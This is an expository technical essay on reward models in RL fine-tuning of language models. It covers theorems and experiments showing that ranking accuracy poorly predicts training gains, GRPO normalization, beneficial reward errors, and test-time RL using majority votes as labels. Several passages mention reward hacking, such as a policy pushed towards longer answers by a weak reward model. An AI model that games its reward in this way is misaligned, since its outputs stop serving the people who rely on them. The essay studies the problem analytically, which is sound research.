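Theorem 2 shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can teach far more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly. For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct two reward models. The first ranks every pair correctly, but all its scores lie within an interval of width $1/T$. Its variance is then at most $1/T^2$, so the time needed for a fixed gain grows at least in proportion to $T$, which can be arbitrarily large. The second gives the top score of 1 to a single good output $y^\gamma$ and low scores to all the others, which it ranks in reverse order. It ranks only the pairs that include $y^\gamma$ correctly, which are at most $2/|\mathcal Y|$ of all pairs, where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible outputs. With 1,000 outputs, its accuracy is at most 0.2 per cent. Yet the time it needs is at most proportional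 to $1/\pi_{\theta(0)}(y^\gamma|x)$.

The second reward model is better than its accuracy suggests, because it ranks the right output first, which is what matters here. Even so, "fast" training can take a long time. If the policy writes $y^\gamma$ once in a million attempts, the guaranteed time is a million times some constant, so the theorem doesn't show that random errors are harmless. It does show that ranking accuracy counts thousands of comparisons that hardly affect training and ignores the spacing of scores, which does affect it.

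A fuller version of the theorem covers nearly every combination of accuracies. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. Razin and colleagues stress that high accuracy does not in itself make a reward model a poor teacher, and that accuracy remains desirable because it usually makes reward hacking less likely.

Scores that lie too close together can be spread out by multiplying them all by a large number $c$, which raises their variance by a factor of $c^2$. With exact gradients, this would speed up the first reward model in the theorem. But when gradients are estimated from a few rollouts, scaling also multiplies the noise, and in preliminary experiments it did not change the overall pattern. Scaling also can't correct the spacing in the A, B, C example, because nearly all of P's range separates C from the rest and multiplication doesn't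 change those proportions.

Theorem 3 shows that the best reward model can depend on the policy. The proof uses two reward models, each of which scores a different good output 1 and everything else −1. Suppose one gives the 1 to a correct algebraic proof and the other to an equally good geometric proof. A policy that often writes the algebraic proof and almost never the geometric one learns quickly from the first reward model, but the second gives nearly everything it writes the same score. The second reward model is better for a policy that often writes the geometric proof and almost never the algebraic one. Both policies start with the same expected ground-truth reward, so the difference does not come from one being more capable. By this argument, a single leaderboard cannot rank reward models for every policy.

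### The Pythia experiments

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B, with ArmoRM as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on pairs of outputs labelled by ArmoRM. The share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy itself varied from 0 to 100 per cent across the five, and UltraFeedback supplied the other pairs. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which left every ranking correct but removed almost all the signal on those prompts.

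| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

These variances are comparable because the researchers first rescaled every reward so that its scores on 5,000 sampled outputs had a standard deviation of 1. Each variance is therefore roughly the share of a reward's total variance that comes from differences between outputs for the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which the policy cannot learn from because training compares an output only with other outputs for the same prompt. The useful share was only about a quarter for ArmoRM, compared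 with 63 per cent for the reward model trained entirely on the policy's own outputs.

The policy then trained for six epochs using RLOO, with two outputs per prompt and a KL penalty of 0.05. The flattened ground truth raised the real ground-truth reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, an imperfect reward model worked better than the real ground truth. This lead did not last in long runs, and the flattened ground truth moved the policy much less for the same gain in ground-truth reward, both of which fit the case for accuracy.

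Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in ground-truth reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94, was the average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both the policy's own outputs and others. This fits the theory that variance determines how fast the policy learns and accuracy ensures that it learns the right thing.

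The same study includes three variations with the smaller Pythia-1B, and there the correlations with variance are much weaker:

| Setting | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

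In the third setting, all the reward models except the flattened one had nearly the same variance, from 0.69 to 0.76, so variance could explain little of the difference in their gains. Each correlation also rests on only six reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, and the researchers note that a different selection could change how accuracy correlates with the gain. The experiments clearly show that accuracy can fail as a predictor, but they give weaker support to the idea that variance alone could replace it, and the combined measure did better in every setting.

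### Public reward models

For a more realistic test than the flattened copy, Razin and colleagues used each of four public reward models to train several policies for two epochs. The table gives the gain in ground-truth reward, with each reward model's RewardBench score in brackets. Names such as GRM-Llama are short for the public reward models, and policies marked "Instruct" had learned to follow instructions before the experiment.

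| Policy and algorithm | GRM-Llama (90.9) | GRM-Gemma (88.4) | RM-Tulu (74.5) | RM-Gemma (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, RLOO | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RLOO | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, RLOO | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B, RLOO | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RLOO | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
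| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, RLOO | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |
| Pythia-1B, GRPO | 0.067 | **0.131** | 0.101 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 0.281 | **0.290** | 0.274 | 0.279 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO | **0.159** | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.140 |

The three policies with about a billion parameters support Theorem 3, because under RLOO each did best with a different reward model. RM-Tulu, for instance, trained Llama-3.2-1B better than two reward models that score about 15 points higher on RewardBench. For all three larger policies, however, the reward model with the highest benchmark score worked best, although its lead for the last of these policies was within the variation between runs.

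RM-Gemma fails in the opposite way from the flattened copy. It had the highest reward variance for every policy but the lowest accuracy on the policies' own outputs. In the RLOO runs, policies trained with RM-Gemma gained the most on the reward they were trained on, 0.90 for Llama-3.2-1B against 0.48 with GRM-Llama, but their ground-truth reward rose slightly less. High variance makes a policy learn a reward model's preferences faster, including the mistaken ones.

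*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training general-purpose reasoning models, compared reward models of different sizes and similarly found that higher RewardBench scores did not reliably lead to better results on the chat benchmark ArenaHard. Resistance to reward hacking mattered more. A reward model with 7 billion parameters pushed the policy towards longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept answer length much more stable and gave the best chat results. So a reward model can have a weakness that doesn't show in its benchmark score and appears only when a policy is optimised against it.

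Razin and colleagues show that an imperfect external reward can beat a more accurate one within a limited budget. None of their experiments used a self-generated reward. Their first theorem holds for a reward from any source, but it assumes that the scoring rule stays fixed, whereas a majority vote or confidence score changes with the policy. Others inferred that the policy itself might be a good source of imperfect but useful rewards.

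### Does GRPO cancel the problem?

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so under GRPO the flattened copy of the ground truth would train a policy almost exactly as well as the original. The most striking result of the Pythia experiments therefore depends on using RLOO. Razin and colleagues ran GRPO only with the public reward models, and the best reward model still varied between policies, though less than under RLOO.

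Those GRPO runs provide a stronger reply than the choice of winners does. They differed from the RLOO runs only in the algorithm, so they also sampled two outputs per prompt. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *GradAlign* (2026), a paper on selecting training data, points out that with two rewards this removes the size of their difference and keeps only its sign. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the policy learned only which output scored higher, so ranking accuracy should have mattered most here. GRM-Llama and GRM-Gemma each ranked 70.0 per cent of Pythia-1B's output pairs correctly, yet the policy gained 0.067 from one and 0.131 from the other. It therefore matters which pairs a reward model gets wrong, even when the spacing of scores has no effect.

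When rewards can take more than two values, division can change the direction of the expected update as well as its size, as a counterexample in *GradAlign* shows. The same thing happens in the A, B, C example. With groups of eight, 92 per cent of groups contain no C. In those groups P's scores are all 0 or 0.02, and after division that gap counts for as much as Q's gap of 1. This removes the slow start, and the policy learns about as fast from P as from Q. But P now pushes B's score up about sixteen times as hard as C's, whereas without division it pushes C's up eleven times as hard as B's. P therefore favours B, as Q does, at least until the policy has largely stopped writing A.

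Small gaps between scores may also be only noise. If a reward model gives four equally good answers slightly different scores because of their wording, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns those differences into full-sized advantages. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reasoning collapse in agents trained with reinforcement learning, proves that this division makes the minimum noise in a prompt's update inversely proportional to its reward variance. Halving the variance doubles that minimum, all else being equal.

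A better remedy may be to change the spacing of the scores. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) builds on the theory of Razin and colleagues. It adjusts the rewards for each prompt to raise their variance while keeping their order and expected value the same. In its experiments, GRPO with this adjustment outperformed ordinary GRPO. A uniform change of scale has no effect in GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation, so the improvement suggests that the relative spacing of the scores matters.

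Rewards of only 0 or 1, as an answer key gives, are simpler, because there is just one gap. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived the exact size of the update in this case. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are correct, then

$$g_{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad g_{\text{no division}}=\sigma^2\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

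where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions that make the correct and the incorrect rollouts more probable. Division removes one factor of $\sigma$ and leaves the other, so low variance still weakens the update. A group of eight with one correct answer has $\sigma=0.33$, against 0.5 for an even split. For the same difference in directions, its update is 44 per cent as large as the evenly split group's without division and 66 per cent as large with it.

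That partial correction can help considerably on hard prompts. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter, and took their starting difficulties from a large set of maths problems. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter had reached an average success rate of 99 per cent with division and 88 per cent without. But the simulation had no language model, so it left out any interference between prompts.

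Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested division on real language models in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. They interpret it as an adaptive step size that takes larger steps on prompts where the objective curves less. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, division made no difference for the first 100 steps, when many groups were entirely right or entirely wrong. By step 300, the model trained with division was ahead of the one trained without it by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones, but the gap then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the two methods finished about level. So division helps when prompts differ in how much signal they provide, but it can't create a signal when every answer in a group gets the same reward.

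No form of division helps a group whose rewards are all equal, which Bay and Yearick call silent. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts is silent with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

Even a perfectly accurate answer key provides no signal when every answer in a group is wrong. At a pass rate of 2 per cent, this happens in about 85 per cent of groups of eight ($0.98^8\approx0.85$). The policy needs 35 rollouts to have an even chance of at least one correct answer, and 27 per cent of groups of 64 still contain none.

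Silent groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. On average, 44 per cent of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17 per cent would still give none with groups of 64. The algorithm DAPO discards silent groups and samples others to replace them. This was the fastest method in the simulation, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples. It also cannot help with the 4 per cent of Big-Math problems that Llama never solved, unless the policy begins to produce a correct answer.

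## When errors in the reward speed up learning

In the A, B, C example, reward model Q overrated output B, which was mediocre but common. This gave the policy a faster start than the true reward did, but left it stuck on B. Shang and colleagues prove that the opposite error can be useful. Scoring a common, mediocre output too low may slow early progress but save a great deal of time later. They classify errors as benign, beneficial or harmful by their effect on the rise in ground-truth reward.

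### How a mediocre output crowds out the best one

The theory covers a single prompt with a finite set of outputs, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The policy is a linear softmax, meaning that each output $y$ has a fixed feature vector $\phi(y)$ and a probability proportional to $\exp(\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle)$. If the feature vectors all have length one and are at right angles to each other, every output in effect has its own adjustable score. Its probability then changes at the rate

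$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)\Big(\pi(y)A(y)-\sum_z\pi(z)^2A(z)\Big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage. The first term in the brackets is the push on the output's own score, and the second is the average push over everything the policy writes. An output gains probability only if its push is above that average, so an output that is better than average can still lose ground.

The controlled experiments use one excellent output, one mediocre output and three bad ones. The table gives the initial pushes and rates of change for one of the starting policies, first with the true reward and then with a reward that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1.

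| Output | Probability | True reward | Push (true reward) | Change in probability | Push (mediocre scored −1) | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.004 | 0.095 | +0.006 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | +0.133 | −0.05 | −0.012 |
| Each bad one | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −0.043 | −0.015 | +0.002 |

With the true reward, the best output has the largest advantage, but the policy samples the mediocre one ten times as often, so training pushes the mediocre one up eight times as hard. The best output therefore becomes rarer, which further weakens the push on it. In a numerical solution of the equations, its probability falls to about 0.0002 before it recovers, and it takes more than 30,000 units of time to reach 0.9. With the wrong score for the mediocre output, the best output reaches 0.9 in about 15 units.

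At first, the expected ground-truth reward falls slightly under the wrong reward but rises quickly under the true one as the policy abandons the bad outputs. The policy trained on the wrong reward overtakes the other only after about a dozen units, so the true reward would work better for a very short run.

Reward variance at the start of training is 0.82 for the true reward and 0.19 for the wrong one, so it would not predict that training on the true reward stalls. Training stalls because the true reward's variance collapses later, once the policy produces almost nothing but the mediocre output.

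### The stalling theorem

The main theorem compares the time each reward needs to bring the expected ground-truth reward within a fixed distance of the maximum. If $\pi_0(y_\star)$ is the best output's starting probability, then

$$t_{\text{true reward}}\ge c_1\,\pi_0(y_\star)^{-14/13},\qquad t_{\text{mediocre scored low}}\le c_2\,\pi_0(y_\star)^{-1}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the rewards and other details of the set-up. As the best output becomes rarer, the first time grows faster than the second, so the gap between them can be made as large as one likes.

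This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The exponents differ by only 1/13, so the best output has to become ten trillion times rarer for the guaranteed ratio between the two times to grow tenfold. The conditions are also strict. With the rewards in the table, the best output must start with a probability below about one in a million, and the bad outputs must together have a probability between 4 and 8 per cent. The experiments are more persuasive. In them, the policy stalls when the best output starts with a probability of 5, 10 or 15 per cent, and it stalls for longer when that output is rarer. The same pattern appeared when Shang and colleagues replaced exact gradients with estimates from sampled outputs.

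### Benign and harmful errors

An error is usually benign if the output's wrong score is still below the policy's starting average. That average is 0 in the table's example, so if a reward gives one of the bad outputs −0.5 instead of −1, training still lowers that output's probability, but less strongly. The average reward never falls during this kind of training, so the output's score stays below average and training never favors it. The exception is when the underrated output is the best one, because then the policy learns to avoid the output it should produce.

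Errors on very rare outputs are also benign, at least for a while. If the policy writes an absurd answer once in 10,000 attempts and the reward for it is wrongly 1 instead of −1, the initial push on that answer is only about 0.0001. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy stays close to one trained on the true reward, but their proof requires the output to be exponentially rarer for longer training runs. An error that is harmless in a short run may therefore matter in a long one, as the bonus for the word "absolutely" did in the experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues.

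The most familiar harmful error is scoring a bad output above the best one, which leads to reward hacking. Another kind slows learning without changing the final result. Suppose the common output in the table is really worth −1 and the reward wrongly gives it 0.8. The policy is trained on the same scores as before, so it follows the same path and eventually reaches the best output. But for more than 30,000 units of time, it mostly produces an output that is as bad as any other. Ranking accuracy would not distinguish this error from a harmless one.

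### When two outputs resemble each other

So far, pushing one output up has had no direct effect on the score of any other, though in a real network it would. The general equation for an output's score includes this effect:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle=\sum_z\pi(z)A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$$

If the mediocre and best outputs have opposed features, pushing the policy towards the mediocre output also pushes it away from the best one. The stall then lasts longer, and from some starting points the policy never reaches the best output.

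If a mediocre output and the best output have similar features, rewarding the mediocre one can help. A proof with one gap, for example, may share most of its steps with a complete proof, so learning to write the first may help a policy learn to write the second. Shang and colleagues prove that when the similarity is high enough, giving the mediocre output a low score stops the policy from ever making the best output more likely than the mediocre one, so this error is harmful instead of beneficial. To predict whether the error will help or harm, a developer would have to know which outputs are mediocre, how common they are and how similar they are to better ones.

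### A version of accuracy that ignores some mistakes

Although developers rarely know all this, they can at least stop penalizing a reward model for errors that probably do no harm. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy. For a preferred output $y^+$ and rejected outputs $y_1^-,\dots,y_K^-$, a reward model $r$ is counted as correct if

$$\max_k r(y_k^-)<\max\big\{r(y^+),\,\bar V\big\}$$

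where $\bar V$ is the policy's average score on the prompt, estimated from ten samples. Suppose a reward model gives the preferred output 2 and the rejected one 3. Ordinary accuracy counts a mistake. Harm-aware accuracy counts one only if the policy's average is 3 or less, because otherwise training would push both outputs down. This can excuse a serious mistake if the preferred output was the best available.

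To test the measure, they trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM as the ground truth. The results they publish for each reward model give the following rank correlations between accuracy and the gain in ground-truth reward:

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Ordinary accuracy, RewardBench 2 prompts |
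|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Harm-aware accuracy is clearly better for the two Llama models and makes almost no difference for the others. For Qwen, it still counts almost every mistake, probably because the base model's initial answers are so poor that most outputs in the dataset score above its average.

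Harm-aware accuracy also helped in choosing a single reward model for the Llama policies. The reward model that scored highest on it was the best choice for both the 3B and 1B policies. The one with the highest ordinary accuracy gave 26 per cent less improvement than the best choice for the 3B policy and 18 per cent less for the 1B policy. For OLMo, harm-aware accuracy did slightly worse than ordinary accuracy, with improvement falling 22 per cent short of the best choice, compared with 16 per cent.

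A variant that gave less weight to improbable outputs did not consistently help, so errors on rare outputs are probably not the main reason ordinary accuracy predicts poorly here.

In the RewardBench 2 column, accuracy appears to be a poor guide to which reward model trains the better policy, especially for OLMo, where the more accurate reward models nearly always trained the worse policy. The researchers relabelled the benchmark's examples with ArmoRM, so that reward models and policies were judged against the same ground truth, and left out the "Ties" section, so these are not the official scores. The prompts also differ from those used in training, which the researchers consider the main problem.

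The choice of ground truth also matters a great deal. With Skywork-V2 instead of ArmoRM as the ground truth for the Llama 1B policy, the correlation was 0.76 for ordinary accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy, both measured on the training prompts. Five of the 13 reward models belonged to the same Skywork family as the new ground truth, which probably raised both correlations. Even so, accuracy is sometimes a better predictor than the main experiments suggest.

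How well a reward model works can depend heavily on the policy it trains. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward ranked 82.8 per cent of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly, which placed it in the middle of the 13 reward models. It gave OLMo the largest gain of all 13, but it lowered the ground-truth reward of the Llama 1B policy by 1.9, while every other reward model raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. Neither version of accuracy predicted this drop. When a GPT model compared the Llama policy's answers from before and after training, it preferred the new ones less than 1 per cent of the time.

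### When partial credit hurts

The theory also applies to rewards that a program computes. Suppose a response has to meet two requirements. The policy meets only the easier one in 60 per cent of its attempts, both in 1 per cent and neither in the rest. If each requirement earns half a point, the average reward is 0.31. The push towards half-right responses is then 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.114, compared with 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.007 for fully correct ones. If only full success earns a point, training makes half-right responses slightly less likely and fully correct ones more likely.

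Shang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 4,000 prompts. In one experiment, every response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. When each requirement earned half a point, the policy learned only the easier one, starting with a verb. When it earned a point only for meeting both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Both schemes usually worked when the policy initially met the two requirements about equally often, as with including exactly 13 numbers and putting each word on a new line.

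So withholding partial credit is risky, and helps only if the policy finds some fully correct responses early on. In other experiments, the policy learned both requirements when given partial credit, even though one started out much easier, while rewarding only full success sometimes failed completely. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best approach for very hard tasks was to give partial credit first and later reward only full success.

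### Older work on limited agents

Years earlier, *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) had asked whether a reinforcement-learning agent should pursue exactly what its designer wants. The paper separated two roles that a reward usually plays. A fitness function measures how well the agent does by the designer's standard, and a reward function guides the agent's learning. The optimal reward function is whichever one leads to the highest expected fitness, even if it is very different from the fitness function.

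In one of their simulations, an agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating increased its fitness, but it could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best one penalized the agent more for being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) than for being only hungry (−0.01), although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because agents that gained too much from drinking did not eat often enough.

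Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attributed such results to the agent's limitations. Their simulated bird searched three corridors for worms, and the designer wanted it to eat as many as possible. In one version, the bird could not see a worm until it reached it and could not remember where it had already looked. Rewarded only for eating, it caught less than one worm per 100,000 steps, compared with the 600 it would have caught by moving at random. With an added bonus for actions it had not tried recently in the same situation, it caught about 7,450. An agent that could keep track of where it had looked caught about 11,530.

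In another version the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The bonus made no difference to a bird that didn't plan at all or to one that could plan eight steps, enough to reach any worm. At planning depths in between, the bonus helped considerably, sometimes as much as two more steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a reward other than its designer's goal.

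Policy gradient is limited in much the same sense. It can move the policy only a little at a time, and mostly towards outputs the policy already produces. A learner that could search all outputs at once would immediately find the best one under the true reward, so a wrong score for the mediocre output would not help it.

In both sets of simulations, the researchers found the helpful rewards by trying many candidates and measuring the results against the designer's true goal. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method for improving the reward while the agent is running, but the method still measures improvement against that goal. The beneficial error in the stalling theorem also requires outside knowledge, because someone has to know that the common output is mediocre and that a better one exists.

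A policy that scores its own outputs without labels has no such knowledge, and nothing in the theory implies that its errors will be the beneficial kind. If the five outputs in the first table were different answers to a question, a majority vote over many samples would give the mediocre answer a reward of 1 and the best answer a reward of 0, and training would make the mediocre answer permanent.

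## The case for the policy's own estimates

If a policy can learn poorly from an accurate reward, it might learn well from a less accurate one that suits it, and its own guesses are an obvious candidate. Zuo and colleagues draw this conclusion in their paper on TTRL, which appeared in April 2025 and was accepted at NeurIPS that September. In explaining why TTRL works, they note that more accurate reward models are not necessarily better teachers, and that scores estimated by the policy itself therefore "may offer more suitable guidance for learning".

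The preprint's June 2025 version still appears to swap two citations in this passage. It cites *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2020) for the point about reward models, but that point is the main finding of Razin and colleagues.

The paper states the inference in one sentence without developing it. Readers can judge the inference by how well TTRL works and whether the theory supports it.

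### How TTRL trains a policy

TTRL trains a policy on the questions of a test without showing it the answers, then measures how well it does on the same questions. Each time a question comes up in training, the method goes through four steps:

1. The policy writes 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most common one as the label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the responses for training, which saves computing time, and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the label and 0 to the others.
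4. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages and updates the policy.

When the question comes up again, the updated policy votes afresh, so the label can change. If a share $s$ of the 32 responses matches the label, GRPO's advantages are

$$A_{\text{match}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}},\qquad A_{\text{other}}=-\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}$$

The main demonstration uses AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American school mathematics contest. At the start, the most common answer made up only 16.6 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics. At that share, a response that matches the most common answer gets an advantage of +2.24, and any other response gets −0.45. As the policy's answers become more consistent, the advantage of a matching response shrinks, and once all 32 responses match, the question has no further effect.

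Zuo and colleagues trained the policy with 80 passes through AIME 2024, so it wrote about 5,000 responses to each problem. They made 30 passes through AMC, a set of 83 easier contest problems, and ten through the 500 problems of MATH-500.

### What TTRL achieved

The table shows accuracy before and after training, averaged over 16 sampled responses to each question. Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of the policy for each benchmark. GPQA here means GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

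| Policy | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
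| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The best-known result is the rise from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, or from about four of the 30 problems to about twelve. In the project's code repository, Zuo and colleagues report similar results from three more runs with a preview version of the code. The policy solved 13, 13 and 14 problems in these runs when it always chose its most likely next token.

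Results were weaker where the policy started with less relevant knowledge. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started only slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing and got slightly worse. Llama-3.1-8B gained an average of 8 points across the four benchmarks, compared with 24 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Mistral-Nemo improved on AMC and MATH-500 but fell from 0.8 per cent to zero on AIME 2024. Knowledge of mathematics seems to have mattered more than size, since Qwen2.5-32B scored far below Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 and barely above Qwen2.5-7B.

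Difficulty had a similar effect. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each one separately:

| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain | Average length before (tokens) | Average length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 | 71.2 | 45 | 2,339 | 624 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 76.2 | 43 | 2,125 | 614 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 76.3 | 40 | 2,121 | 672 |
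| 4 | 32.5 | 58.7 | 26 | 1,775 | 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 | 39.2 | 17 | 1,751 | 985 |

The gains shrink as the problems get harder, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to a lack of prior knowledge. But oddly, the untrained policy did hardly better on the easiest problems than on the hardest. Its responses to the easiest ones were also the longest, averaging 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072. The policy could probably solve many of these problems but often kept writing without giving a clear final answer. If so, part of the improvement came from learning to finish its answers, which almost any reward for a clear and consistent answer might teach.

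The measured gain also depends on how responses are generated. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B always chose its most likely next token, it solved 20 per cent of AIME 2024 problems both before and after training, although its average accuracy over sampled responses doubled. Here, training seems to have made typical responses more like the policy's best guess without improving that guess.

Training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others, so the policy did not merely memorise its own answers to the test questions. But TTRL was sensitive to its settings. Some attempts on AIME 2024 failed because the sampling temperature or batch size was unsuitable, and the policy's answers stayed as scattered as before. Choosing the settings by test accuracy would require the labels that TTRL is meant to do without.

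Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, reran TTRL on five models and six benchmarks. They used 32 responses for each vote and eight for training, and reported the last checkpoint even if an earlier one was better. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four, and training collapsed in the other three. In the worst of the four falls, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct dropped from 39.5 to 10.9 per cent on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. So TTRL usually helps on mathematics, but without labels a developer might not notice when it fails.

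### Beating the starting vote, and approaching the answer key

Zuo and colleagues compare TTRL with two reference points, one of which is the accuracy of the starting policy's majority vote. Older forms of self-training imitate the responses this vote selects, so its accuracy limits theirs. After TTRL, a single response was more accurate on average than the starting policy's vote over 64 responses.

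If the policy learned each question separately, rewarding the most common answer would make that answer more common until the policy gave only that answer. The policy would then be right only on the questions where its starting vote was right, so its final accuracy would equal that of the starting vote. To do better, it has to correct some of its wrong votes, most plausibly because what it learns on one question helps with another. On AMC with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the accuracy of single responses and of the vote rose together during training, which fits this explanation.

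Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC and checked which problems it solved at each stage. Most were problems that the starting policy's vote had already got right, and the policy only occasionally solved a new one. Training also failed to preserve some of the starting policy's right answers. The policy can therefore exceed its starting vote, but most of the improvement comes from reliably giving, in a single response, an answer it could already have found by voting.

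Zuo and colleagues also compared TTRL with the same training using the true test answers as labels. TTRL's learning curve came close to that of training on the true answers, and they write that on challenging tasks even a 1.5-billion-parameter policy can reach the same level. They treat training on the true answers as an upper bound, so the experiment shows that votes can be nearly as good as true answers but gives no reason to think they are better.

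*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) includes benchmark scores on which TTRL does slightly better than GRPO with true labels. Averaged over five benchmarks, TTRL scores 39.6 and GRPO 38.6 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and 46.6 and 46.0 with Qwen3-1.7B. These averages are calculated from the paper's individual scores, because its printed averages do not match them and put GRPO ahead for the first model. But TTRL was trained on the test questions themselves, while GRPO was trained on labelled training questions. That difference could easily explain a one-point lead, even if TTRL's reward was worse.

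### From the theorems to the policy's own scores

The argument that Zuo and colleagues compress into a sentence can be set out as follows:

1. Ranking accuracy alone does not determine how well a reward trains a policy.
2. A reward also has to separate the outputs that this particular policy is likely to write.
3. A policy's own estimates are about exactly those outputs, and they change as the outputs change.
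4. So the policy's own estimates may teach it better than a more accurate external reward.

Theorems by Razin and colleagues show that accuracy alone does not make a reward model effective for training, but accuracy still matters. In their proof, the policy learns quickly from an inaccurate reward model, but that model still gives its highest score to a good output. A reward model that gave its highest score to a bad output would lead the policy to that output just as quickly.

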